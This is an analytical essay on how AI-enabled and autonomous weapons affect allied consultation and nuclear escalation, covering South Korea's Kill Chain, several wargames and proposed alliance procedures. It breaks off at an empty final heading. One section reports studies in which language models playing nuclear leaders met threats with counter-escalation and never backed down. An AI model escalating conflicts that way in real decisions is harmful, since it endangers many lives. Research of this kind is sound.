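In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects incoming nuclear missiles. Kunertova (2026) explains in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that Russia's published doctrine already allowed a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces, and that Russia revised the doctrine later that year to put more emphasis on air attacks, explicitly including drones. Moscow did not answer the Armavir strike with nuclear weapons, so hitting a dual-use target need not be catastrophic. But Russia might interpret the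 same damage differently if an American drone had caused it, because the United States, unlike Ukraine, has nuclear weapons with which to exploit a blinded radar.

Mobile missile launchers are harder to spare than fixed radars. A planner can mark a radar as off limits, and software will follow that restriction more reliably than a tired pilot. But launchers move, and North Korea has tested missiles that it says could carry tactical nuclear weapons, which are less powerful and meant for use on or near a battlefield. A drone hunting for launchers can recognise the truck but can't tell whether the warhead is nuclear. A human pilot can't either, though the pilot's commander could still call off the hunt after the first few trucks.

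Heavy losses can also force an earlier decision about whether to make a nuclear threat. For example, an ally with 240 interceptors that fires two at each incoming missile can engage 120 missiles. If one missile arrives each minute, the interceptors last two hours, but if four arrive each minute, they last 30 minutes. Automation helps the defenders keep up with the faster attack, but doing so uses up their interceptors sooner. Without automation, more missiles would get through. In either case, the ally may soon have little left to ask for except a nuclear threat from the guarantor.

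At a conference in August 2026, Colby said he feared a surprise mass attack on the United States less than a local conventional war in which somebody used a nuclear weapon. With very little time to decide, one side might mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack and respond on a far larger scale than the other expected, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*.

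### South Korea's plan to strike first

South Korea faces this problem most acutely because it has a plan to attack nuclear weapons with conventional ones. Under this plan, called the Kill Chain, South Korean forces would destroy North Korean missiles, and possibly the leaders and command posts that control them, if a nuclear launch seemed imminent. The plan dates from the early 2010s and is one of three, alongside missile defence and massive conventional retaliation if the North has already used a nuclear weapon.

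When South Korean officials first presented the Kill Chain, they aimed to complete it within 30 minutes: one minute to detect a launcher, one to identify it, three to decide whether to strike and 25 to hit it. The three minutes for a decision are barely enough to brief a president. North Korea has since made the task harder by building solid-fuel missiles, which give less warning because they don't need fuelling before launch.

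The decision to fire would fall to the highest authority in Seoul, as Work (2023) describes in *Navigating South Korea's Plan for Preemption*. In practice that means the president. Since 2024 South Korea has had a Strategic Command to carry out such an order. It controls missiles, stealth fighters and submarines that the army, air force and navy used to manage separately, and it answers to South Korea's own Joint Chiefs of Staff.

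The South Korean Strategic Command's tie to the Americans is less clear. In wartime an American general commands the allied forces through the Combined Forces Command, but in peacetime South Korea controls its own troops. A pre-emptive strike would come at the boundary between the two, when the war might be minutes old or not yet begun. In 2023, some South Korean politicians and officers wanted to keep the Strategic Command independent so that Washington couldn't delay a strike. The American and South Korean presidents agreed that year to "closely connect" it with the Combined Forces Command, which Work interprets as an American effort to limit that independence.

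South Korea has long wanted to take over wartime control of its forces. In October 2026, one of its defence officials complained that repeated changes to the conditions could make the transfer impossible (Park, 2026, *'Moving goalposts' could make OPCON transfer impossible, Seoul official warns*). A transfer would put a South Korean general in charge of the combined forces, but it would not by itself settle when Seoul must consult Washington about the Kill Chain.

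The governments have not published a rule on what Seoul must tell the United States, or how early. A former senior American official told Smith (2022), a Reuters reporter, that a pre-emptive strike "would not be an act of self defence" and so had to be an alliance decision, taken in consultation with the United States. Mark Esper, a former US defence secretary, told Smith that self-defence can include pre-emptive strikes. Esper did not claim that Seoul could strike without consulting the United States, but his view contradicts the official's reason for requiring consultation.

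The allies' joint war plan of 2015 also includes pre-emptive strikes, according to Yang's *Two Reasons Why South Korea and the U.S. Are Creating a New Operational Plan*. South Korea relied heavily on American surveillance, at least in 2023, so the Americans would probably see the same launcher at about the same time. That gives Washington a chance to object, but not a right to be consulted, and the chance will shrink as Seoul adds its own satellites.

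South Korea has good reasons to want a plan it can carry out alone, since it fears abandonment and American forces might be busy elsewhere. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) argues that Seoul should be able to disable North Korea's chain of command before anyone can execute a launch order, because retaliation would come too late to save those killed in the attack. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile researcher, called pre-emption both the military plan most likely to succeed and the one most likely to "start a nuclear war".

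### Why Kim might fire early

Suppose Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, believes that the South will strike with probability p. Firing first costs him F, the damage from the war he starts. If he waits and the South does strike, he gets his own missiles away in time with probability q, which also costs him F. Otherwise he loses his weapons, at a cost of L. If he waits and no strike comes, he loses nothing. Firing first looks better to him when

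p > F / (q × F + (1 − q) × L)

Take F as 50 and L as 100, or 200 if the strike is likely to kill him as well. The numbers are invented.

| Chance that Kim can launch in time (q) | p needed if he would lose his weapons | p needed if he would also lose his life |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.27 |

A faster Kill Chain lowers q, the chance that Kim can respond to an attack. If he is nearly sure that he can respond, firing first makes sense only when he is almost certain that an attack is coming. If he expects to lose both his weapons and his life within minutes, firing first makes sense even when he thinks the chance of an attack is only about one in four. In this example, threatening the leader harms stability more than speeding up the missiles does, at least when q is 50 percent or lower. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment,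 made a similar point to Reuters when he called threats to kill a nuclear-armed state's leaders "uniquely dangerous".

Kim Jong Un can make it more likely that North Korea would retaliate after his death by authorizing subordinates to launch nuclear weapons if he dies. North Korea's doctrine already provides for delegating launch authority, according to Cronin's *Will Artificial Intelligence Lead to War?*. Delegation would make Kim less anxious to fire first, but it would also let more people start a nuclear war by mistake, as the American instructions delegating launch authority did in the 1950s.

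The formula applies only once a crisis has begun. If the Kill Chain convinces Kim that a nuclear attack would fail, he may never start a crisis, and South Korean planners would say that deterring him is the Kill Chain's purpose.

The South is under pressure to fire early too. Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that a larger northern arsenal can threaten the South's own missile bases and command posts. Seoul can spread its missiles out and keep more of them ready to fire, but the North can respond by building more weapons. A South Korean president might then have to decide whether to pre-empt a northern strike before that strike destroys the means of doing so.

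The automation South Korea has announced is far more limited than this. In October 2026 its defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI centres, which will train robots to clear mines, dispose of explosives and check for dangerous chemicals (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). None of those jobs involves launching a missile, but software can affect the Kill Chain without firing anything. Finding launchers sooner would give the president more than three minutes to decide, but if the software found twenty at once, three minutes would allow only nine seconds for each.

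### Joint planning for conventional and nuclear forces

The allies' main answer is conventional–nuclear integration, in which South Korean conventional forces support US-led nuclear operations (Herald Business, *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance*). For example, South Korean fighters might suppress air defences ahead of an American bomber. The Swedish research institute ISDP (2026) traces this approach to a broader shift in American strategy.

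In April 2025 South Korea's Strategic Command led Iron Mace, a five-day tabletop exercise with the United States, after a course on the effects of nuclear weapons, according to Asia Economy's *South Korea and U.S. Conduct Combined Nuclear and Conventional Tabletop Exercise*. That year, American forces in Korea also set up a directorate for integration. In December the chairs of the Nuclear Consultative Group said that such exercises improved the allies' joint decision-making for a nuclear crisis, according to the Department of Defense.

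The statement from that December meeting also omitted an earlier phrase about "joint planning and execution" of nuclear strategy. The Korea Times' *US reaffirms extended deterrence commitment to S. Korea under Trump's 2nd term* (2025) reports that South Korea's defence ministry denied any weakening and said cooperation was deepening. Six months later, the group was still developing integration and reviewing how the two governments would consult in a nuclear crisis, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting* (2026). The chairs did sign guidelines for protecting the secrets they would have to share. Quick consultation would be difficult without such guidelines.

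As far as the public record shows, this planning starts from an American nuclear operation and covers what South Korea can add to it. The Kill Chain raises the reverse problem, in which a South Korean conventional strike creates the nuclear crisis. Linking the Strategic Command to the Combined Forces Command should help, because American officers would at least know the plans. The link also makes it harder for Washington to say that Seoul acted alone.

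Integration may also make South Korean fighter flights more alarming to North Korea. If the fighters train to clear the way for American nuclear bombers, North Korean officers who see the fighters take off may wonder whether the bombers are following.

### Two views of the nuclear threshold

Many researchers think military AI makes nuclear war more likely. According to Kunertova's survey of their work, some fear accidents inside nuclear command systems, and others fear that AI-enabled conventional weapons will threaten nuclear forces or encourage a first strike. Cronin adds that AI-assisted speed could make deterrence irrelevant in Korea, especially because officers have no military channel to the North to explain a mistake.

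Kunertova's own report for the Atlantic Council concludes instead that AI-enabled attacks do not on their own raise or lower the threshold, because governments respond to what the attacker hit, how much damage it did and who died.

Part of the evidence comes from a closed workshop in Washington, where experts considered a fast, lethal attack by AI-enabled drones on the Baltic region and ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They rejected the nuclear option, a weapon designed to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. They also thought enemy troops nearby would be more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm.

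The experts' rejection of the nuclear option is unsurprising, since it meant setting off a warhead over NATO's own territory to stop drones. They were also imagining NATO's choices, and a North Korean leader who expects to die within the hour might choose differently. The workshop is decent evidence that Western officials would not resort to nuclear weapons merely because AI had guided an attack. It is much weaker evidence about accidents, and Kunertova accepts that speed, autonomy and opacity can increase the risk of unintended escalation.

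The two views conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a government would consider using nuclear weapons once it had lost 40 missile launchers. It would reach that point in eight hours if crews destroyed five launchers an hour, but in one hour if machines destroyed 40. The threshold is the same in both cases, consistent with Kunertova's argument, but the allies have seven fewer hours to consult in the second.

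For Korea, the argument from effects is not very reassuring. If the danger of a strike depends on its target, then a strike on nuclear missiles is about as dangerous as a conventional attack can be, whether a person or a computer found the missiles.

The Pentagon is also deliberately trying to influence the nuclear threshold. It is reviewing its guidance on nuclear use to give the president more options for limited nuclear use in a regional war. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said that a wider mix of conventional and nuclear options would raise an adversary's threshold for using nuclear weapons in a region. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) raises the question of whether the United States will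 instead rely more on threats to start a nuclear war. Both could happen. Limited options may make the guarantee more believable to a protected ally, but they also make nuclear use near its cities more likely.

### If the presidents talk only after the first hour

Suppose South Korea detects a North Korean launcher and fires at it, and North Korea shells the batteries that fired. Automatic defences then fire at everything in the air, and drones hunt for launchers on both sides of the border. An hour after the first shot, the South Korean and American presidents begin to discuss nuclear weapons.

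After a fast conventional clash, the American president still has the whole nuclear decision to make, and South Korea can still argue for or against nuclear use. Consulting this late is worthwhile if only because the two leaders now know things they could only have guessed at earlier, such as whether the first strike worked and whether the North has used a nuclear weapon.

South Korea can no longer ask the Americans to keep away from launchers that might carry nuclear warheads, because its own drones have already hit several. If it has used up most of its interceptors, it needs help within minutes and is poorly placed to object to what the Americans propose. Some of the radars that would show what the North is preparing may be gone. If Kim has let his officers launch on their own authority, some of them may not learn in time that he has accepted an offer.

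South Korea also loses its best means of influencing Washington. Before the first shot, it could offer to hold back its own strike in return for a say in what the United States did next. An hour later it has no strike left to hold back, and the American president may be thinking mainly about the North Korean missiles that can reach California.

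## What wargames have found about escalation

No two presidents have had to start talks an hour into a war fought largely by machines, but researchers have acted out parts of such a crisis in wargames, in which people play governments or commanders in an invented conflict. Some of these games suggest that machines make escalation more likely, and others that they make it less likely.

### RAND's game in East Asia

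The game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* comes closest to an alliance crisis. RAND set China against the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all four had fielded large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a summary of the moves in December 2020. All the clashes in the summary involved Japan, so the game is less informative about Korea.

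In the wargame, China left many battlefield decisions to AI, but its forces were still mostly crewed because it had modernised slowly. The United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent uncrewed craft forward. But during a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, they set their missile defences to fire automatically.

China opened the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that supported Chinese commanders' decisions. The attack achieved little because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on Laoshi. When the allies held their exercise with the missile defences set to automatic, China watched and took no other action.

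China then followed its AI's instructions and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The blockade baffled the American players and failed. China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent out anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

Nobody had died by this point. The allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on both fleets. The fleets took casualties and withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

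People decided to sink the submarine, the move that widened the conflict most, but machines had contributed to that decision. The allies couldn't tell what the AI-directed blockade was for, and China may have thought it could destroy uncrewed ships and aircraft at little risk. RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems caused inadvertent escalation in the game. But the moves in the Sasakawa account illustrate misunderstanding better than speed, since none depended on a weapon firing before anyone could stop it.

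RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if, for example, an adversary thinks about how many Americans it would have to kill while an ally looks at how much the guarantor has sent. Players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve. If the allies meant their automatic missile defences as such a signal, it had no visible effect on China.

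RAND judged escalation less likely, and mistakes less serious, when people made the decisions and machines were in the line of fire, which was roughly how the allies fought. It judged escalation much more likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, which was closer to China's approach. However, the allies' approach left them reacting while China chose when to escalate. An ally with a blockaded port might be less willing than its guarantor to accept that for the sake of restraint.

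### An AI that misfires near Taiwan

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) describes a wargame that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in autumn 2025. American political staffers and China specialists from both parties played vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission, advising Xi Jinping during a confrontation with American ships near Taiwan.

In one wargame, a Chinese naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region, tell friend from foe and fire at threats. The hub had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been in combat. The players could let it fire by itself or require a human order first. Every group required the order and kept that requirement as the crisis got worse.

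A few days later in the story, the system malfunctioned anyway and fired on an American vessel, killing some of those on board. American politicians demanded revenge. US ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Donald Trump was close to declaring a formal alliance with Taiwan. The Chinese system's malfunction was pushing the United States towards extending its protection to a new ally.

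Because the malfunction was scripted, the game can't show how likely such a misfire is or whether a human in the loop would prevent one. It does show that these players were very reluctant to let the machine fire by itself, and Keating concludes the same about most people.

Hoover had already run a version with players on the American side. *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, dates it between August 2023 and November 2024. The players' briefing, in the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), describes a similar system for an American carrier group. According to the briefing, full autonomy would improve combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent, so limiting the system's autonomy meant giving up some or all of that gain.

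*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, analysed the choices of 214 experts who played this version in 48 teams. Each team first recommended rules for using the system. In the next move, the president used it regardless of the team's advice, and it killed members of China's maritime militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

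The researchers randomly varied how accurate the teams thought the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. Neither made a detectable difference to the recommendations, although China's behaviour did affect the teams' later choices. If officials pay so little attention to accuracy when they set firing rules, guarantors have more reason to worry about entrapment by an ally's mistake. But the sample was small, at 48 teams. If a comparison has about 24 teams on each side, and half of them would normally choose an option, a standard test would often miss a difference smaller than roughly 40 percentage points.

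### When the machine is the victim

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied how military planners respond when someone destroys a machine. In the scenario, the invented country of Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each acting as an American military planning cell with 30 minutes to propose a response.

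Four teams read that the aircraft was a remotely piloted Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died. The drone could not choose or attack targets on its own.

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the other teams did, and two of those also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The drone teams proposed protests, threats of sanctions, and shows of force. One officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator", and another player suggested sending Katunia a bill. Some of them still worried that doing nothing would cast doubt on American resolve, and one team planned to escort future drones with fighters, which would put pilots back within range of Katunia's missiles.

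Seven teams is a small sample, but random assignment makes the pattern fairly persuasive. If three of the teams would have recommended a strike whichever aircraft they read about, the chance of exactly those three being assigned to the crewed group was 1 in 35, or about 3 percent, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Russia's behaviour in 2015 also fits this pattern. It publicly ignored Turkey's destruction of a Russian drone in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian bomber in November, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

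He calls this pattern remote-controlled restraint and accepts that it has limits. Repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, especially from a country with few drones. Adversaries may also shoot down more drones if everyone expects a mild response, as he found in another wargame. In a later book, quoted in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder".

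Dakastan might not have welcomed this restraint. Nobody played its government, which had just seen a hostile neighbour shoot down an American aircraft over its territory. One drone team wanted to move later flights further from the border, which would lower the risk of war but which a nervous ally could easily see as the start of abandonment.

### A rival whose AI is unknown

The 2023 CSIS games behind *Algorithmic Stability* also gave players an ally to defend. Twenty-nine people with at least ten years of national security experience played Green, a nuclear power. Purple, a nuclear rival, attacked Green's treaty ally, Orange. As part of the design, only one of the two groups of players knew how far Purple had adopted AI.

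No machine in the game could fire by itself. In the first round, players chose three responses from a menu of 24, and more than 60 percent in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions. The group that didn't know about Purple's AI used diplomacy more, partly to find out. Purple later bombed Orange's bases, killing four Green advisers, and then attacked Green's satellites and early-warning radars. It would have done so whatever the players chose.

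CSIS concluded that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that the danger lies more in how people use it in a crisis. The lack of a significant difference between the groups supports a narrower claim, that knowing about a rival's AI needn't make experienced officials more aggressive at the start of a crisis. The result provides no evidence about an automatic battery, because the players never faced one.

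### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, told the institution that the definition of a wargame she had published with colleagues requires human players, which would exclude these simulations.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. The models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In some scenarios, backing down would have led other allies to doubt the leader's promises and perhaps defect. Payne also added accidents, in which the game replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model about the change.

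Across the tournament, threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts accelerated when both sides found each other credible. No model gave way, even under acute pressure, though some reduced their level of violence. These results would be worrying for an alliance that relies on believable threats, but they combine all the scenarios. In addition, no player represented the alliance, which served only as a reason for the superpower not to back down.

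The results may depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that models playing two nuclear states avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the designers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they couldn't say whether the objective, the free choice of moves or something else explained the difference from Payne's results.

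In NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (George Mason University, 2024), an AI-run American security council acted more cautiously than a human one in a Taiwan crisis wargame. China invaded when it faced the AI council but backed down against the tougher human one. This is a small counter-example to the idea that AI leaders are always more aggressive.

### Machines that act and machines that are lost

The findings from games with human players conflict less than they seem to, because the games concern different events. The Hoover game involves a machine killing people, and *Wargame of Drones* involves the destruction of a machine by people. RAND's game includes attacks on both machines and people.

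| What was lost | People chose to attack | AI malfunctioned or directed much of the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Machines only | Drone game: four teams, no strikes | RAND: repeated losses, then the allies sank a submarine |
| People | Drone game: three teams, all recommended strikes | Hoover: the script brought the two sides close to war |

The findings in the top row conflict. Lin-Greenberg's players tolerated the loss of one drone, but the allied players in RAND's game eventually killed a crew after losing only machines. Lin-Greenberg's warning about repeated losses could explain the difference. The stakes also differed, since China was blockading Japan in RAND's game as well as destroying equipment. Restraint seems to be easier when only a machine is lost, but it isn't guaranteed.

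Both results apply to the border battery that killed two Russian airmen. If Russia retaliated by destroying the uncrewed battery, *Wargame of Drones* suggests that American officers might not want to strike back, which would reduce the danger of entrapment. But the results give no reason to expect restraint from Russia, which would be responding to the deaths of a crew, as the teams that recommended strikes were.

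### How much a game can prove

RAND's game shows that this kind of escalation is possible, but it provides almost no evidence of how likely it is. If a scenario played only once ends in escalation, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of escalation runs from about 3 percent to 100 percent. League and Dawson argue that most games described as analytic have too few runs and controls to support the claims based on them.

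Designers also scripted some of the escalation. Hoover's machine had to misfire, and Purple had to keep attacking. Lin-Greenberg's game ended once each team had written its plan, so Katunia never responded. His results show how willing teams were to retaliate, but not whether retaliation would have started a wider war.

Players' knowledge that they are in a game can bias the results either way. Lin-Greenberg notes that low stakes and short timetables may make people take more risks, and League and Dawson point out that games encourage players to act. Real leaders might therefore escalate less. But Keating's colleagues could insist on approving every shot without any real sailor dying during the delay. A commander whose ships were burning might hand control to the machine more readily.

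These biases matter less when a game compares two groups. If the setting made Lin-Greenberg's players reckless, it should have affected both the teams with drones and the teams with crewed aircraft, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. This makes his finding the strongest of the group, although it concerns American officers and remotely piloted aircraft. RAND's finding about machine speed is weaker because there was no matching game with slower machines.

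Even a wargame played once can reveal why people make a decision. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that this is a large part of a wargame's value. The American players' confusion over the one-ship blockade is useful in this way because it reveals how an AI's plan could fail as a signal, which planners might not have thought of, even if it would rarely happen.

### The missing game about consultation

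No published game appears to have tested consultation by having allied ministers try to meet while their weapons are firing. RAND's game put Japan and the United States on the same side, but its published findings cover signals and escalation, not whether the two governments could agree in time. Players in CSIS's game wanted to share intelligence privately with allies, but the game included no allied government.

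A wargame that represents only one government can leave out alliance consultation, as the Hoover briefing shows. It lists American forces in Okinawa, Misawa and Yokosuka as available for the crisis, although sending them to fight over Taiwan could have triggered Japan's right to be consulted under the 1960 notes. The American players had to plan for a week and included a deputy secretary of state, but there was no Japanese official who could object.

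Turn-based play also makes it hard to see whether autonomous weapons would leave allies time to consult. If the fighting stops while players talk, the allies always have time, however fast their weapons are. Governments may have run more realistic classified exercises, but they haven't published the results.

A direct test would need to put each government in a separate room and continue a simulated exchange of fire while they tried to reach one another. Researchers could run it at several speeds, keeping the dispute and the players' instructions the same. If ministers took 40 minutes to agree to hold fire and the batteries ran out of interceptors after 30, researchers would have a measured case of consultation finishing too late.

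## Proposed repairs to alliance procedure

Several proposed repairs would make less depend on ministers agreeing while their weapons are firing. Some would settle more before anyone fires, and others would make better use of the first hour after firing starts. Most come from two essays that Burak Oktenli published in July and August 2026. No alliance appears to have adopted any of these repairs in full, although NATO already does some of the same things with human crews.

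### Telling allies the rules in advance

In Global Security Review, Oktenli proposes national authority profiles. Each ally would publish a standard statement of what its systems may engage by themselves, which conditions require a human decision, and how to stop an action already under way. In a second essay, Oktenli calls for the threshold to be machine-readable so that a shared network can apply it.

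With such profiles, Lithuania would know before connecting its microphones to a Latvian gun that the gun might fire without an officer checking first. It could refuse the connection, or supply the data on condition that a person approved each shot. NATO governments already declare their caveats when they lend forces to an allied commander, but these mostly list what a force may not do. A profile would also have to describe what a machine will do on its own.

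The profiles would be hard to write. The American standard calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which nobody can enter in a data field. Oktenli adds that NATO's expert bodies have worked with the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects. The allies would also have to decide whether an officer who approves twelve drones as a group has approved one engagement or twelve.

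Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* recommends formal agreements on where allies will use AI, partly because explicit duties are harder to back out of. One of his models is the 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States on sharing signals intelligence, which put the detailed procedures in a technical appendix. That form would suit firing rules, because ministers could sign the main text and engineers could update the numbers in the appendix. He also suggests starting with narrow agreements, such as the American partnership with Singapore on AI for disaster relief. These are easier to sign, but two governments can agree on disaster relief without learning anything about each other's weapons.

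### Applying the strictest rule

Oktenli wants a shared system to default to the most restrictive threshold that any participant has declared. If Lithuania required human approval, the Latvian gun could not fire until an officer approved, and no ally would be party to a shot that its own rules forbid. NATO's rules of engagement already let a government set stricter rules for its own forces than the common ones, but not looser. Under Oktenli's default, the strictest government's threshold would also apply to every other participant's forces in the system.

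The default could weaken deterrence considerably. It lets drones through while an officer works down the list, and it gets tighter with every country that joins. Suppose eight allies each allow automatic fire in 80 percent of situations, and their exceptions are independent. All eight rules then allow it in only 17 percent of situations (0.8⁸). Real exceptions would overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but the cautious allies would still restrict the exposed ones.

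A milder version would apply the strictest rule only among the countries whose equipment is used for a given shot. Lithuania's rule would then govern the Latvian gun only when the gun relied on Lithuanian data. Latvia might respond by buying its own microphones, which would spare Lithuania any involvement but defeat the purpose of sharing a network.

### Limiting what a gun may do alone

An ally can also restrict its own weapons without waiting for the others. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the group of government experts discussing lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, suggested limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Commanders have long set such limits for particular weapons, but no alliance has published a common set for autonomous ones.

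A limit by target type would have helped the two airmen most. If the battery could fire by itself only at objects too small to carry a person, it would have needed an officer's approval to fire at a light aircraft, provided the radar measured the aircraft's size correctly. An adversary could respond by building bigger drones. Ukraine has already converted light aircraft into long-range attack drones, and an officer would have to check each of those.

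A cap on the number of engagements limits how much damage one software error can do, but it lets more drones through than fully automatic fire. In the example of the twelve drones that arrive within 45 seconds, suppose the battery can engage four by itself before it needs an officer, who can approve two more in the time left. Six get through, compared with none under fully automatic fire and ten under individual approval. An adversary that knew the cap could also send four cheap decoys ahead of the real attack to use it up.

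Time limits on automatic operation may reduce the risk of a crisis less than hoped. In the earlier estimate, which assumed that errors are more dangerous in tense weeks, the ten-year risk was 34 percent. If the ally kept its guns on automatic only in those weeks, it would avoid 18 of the 20 errors, but the risk would fall only to 28 percent.

### Stopping the next shot

Oktenli's "shared reversion standards" would let a coalition halt any member's system through one tested procedure. NATO air defenders already have an emergency order, "hold fire", which tells crews to stop shooting and, if possible, to keep missiles already in flight from hitting. The standards would extend this order to machines that carry it out directly, including the army drones and robots that stay under national command.

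An order to halt comes too late to prevent the first engagement. If the order takes a minute to arrive, a battery that engages one target every five seconds could engage twelve in that time. The halt would still prevent later mistakes, perhaps across every battery with the same software.

Weapons that have lost their radio link won't receive the halt order. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a drone is jammed, the only human inputs are those made before launch. Engineers could program drones to disarm when they lose contact, and the Geneva draft mentions such mechanisms, but a drone that disarms when jammed loses much of its value. A forged halt order would be worse, since it could disable the weapons along a whole border at once.

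Oktenli argues that allies can agree on reversibility, citing guidance on AI agents that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued together in May 2026. The agencies urged organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This is modest evidence, because five agencies risk much less by giving advice about software than 32 governments would by agreeing to let one another switch off their weapons.

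### Who calls whom after a shot

Oktenli would add an autonomy annex to extended deterrence consultations like those between the United States and Japan. The annex would set out in advance how the allies communicate about an autonomous engagement, review it and, where necessary, walk it back. Governments can lower an alert or cancel a second strike, though they cannot undo two deaths. The annex might contain a telephone number, a deadline for the first call and an agreed first statement to the press. Washington would be less likely to learn of a shot forty minutes late, and the ally would know on what terms Washington might disown it.

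Putting the annex in a nuclear document is risky. If Tokyo or Seoul used a nuclear consultation channel because a gun had misfired, Beijing or Pyongyang might think the allies were discussing nuclear weapons. NATO would do better to give the task to the officials who oversee air defence, especially since France stays out of the Nuclear Planning Group. The secret guidelines with Japan and South Korea may already contain something similar.

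The alliance should also call the adversary when an autonomous weapon fires without an order. In a 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, but no alliance appears to have a public equivalent for conventional autonomous weapons. A useful first message would state only that an automatic weapon fired, nobody ordered an attack, and the battery is now holding fire. It shouldn't describe the target, since investigators needed days to identify the missiles that fell in Poland in November. Such a call would weaken deterrence somewhat because it admits a fault, and an adversary may suspect a trick. South Korean officers would struggle to make the call because they have no military line to the North.

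### Recording which rule applied

Oktenli also wants shared systems to log which country's threshold they applied when they acted. For the Latvian gun, a good log would also record the Lithuanian signal, the software version, and the name of the officer who chose the settings. The governments could then use the same record when they argue about blame. NATO's principles include traceability, but no alliance publicly requires its members to record whose rule governed a shot.

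An accurate log can still omit what matters, because it shows how the software classified an aircraft, not what the aircraft was. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone is jammed behind enemy lines, nobody can verify what it detected, even after the strike. A gun on the ground at least retains its recorded data.

Showing the log to Moscow could reveal the firing limit. The ally could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log within minutes. This is a short code that would no longer match the log if anyone altered it. The ally could later show the log to selected investigators and prove that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was published. This would not prove that the sensors had recorded events accurately.

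### Rehearsing disagreement

Allied exercises usually test whether equipment works together. Oktenli proposes exercises in which the allies' thresholds for firing conflict. Controllers could fly a drone along a border where one ally's gun would fire and its neighbour's would not, then see whether the officers noticed and whom they called. Such a test might have caught the Patriot officer's mistake in 2003, when he ordered his launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire. It would do little harm to deterrence if the allies kept the results to themselves. No public exercise appears to have focused on conflicting thresholds.

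Lin-Greenberg also recommends wargames. To speed up decisions, he would give commanders guidelines and authority to respond to AI-enabled attacks without asking their superiors, as NATO considered doing for missile defence. He recognises that junior commanders might use force in ways ministers didn't want, and that an adversary would have more people to deceive with forged orders. He therefore suggests better detection of faked video and audio, possibly by a dedicated allied agency.

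Allies could delegate the power to stop firing more freely than the power to fire. A sergeant who halts a battery by mistake can switch it back on within seconds, though a drone may get through meanwhile.

Lin-Greenberg cites Afghanistan as evidence that such repairs can work. Forces from more than three dozen countries started out there on separate computer networks. NATO planners drafted intelligence-sharing agreements and built a common network, which later became the basis for a wider one. The case gives more reason for optimism about sharing data than about settling authority, since allies who could read the same map still kept their caveats on how their forces could be used.

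### How much to publish

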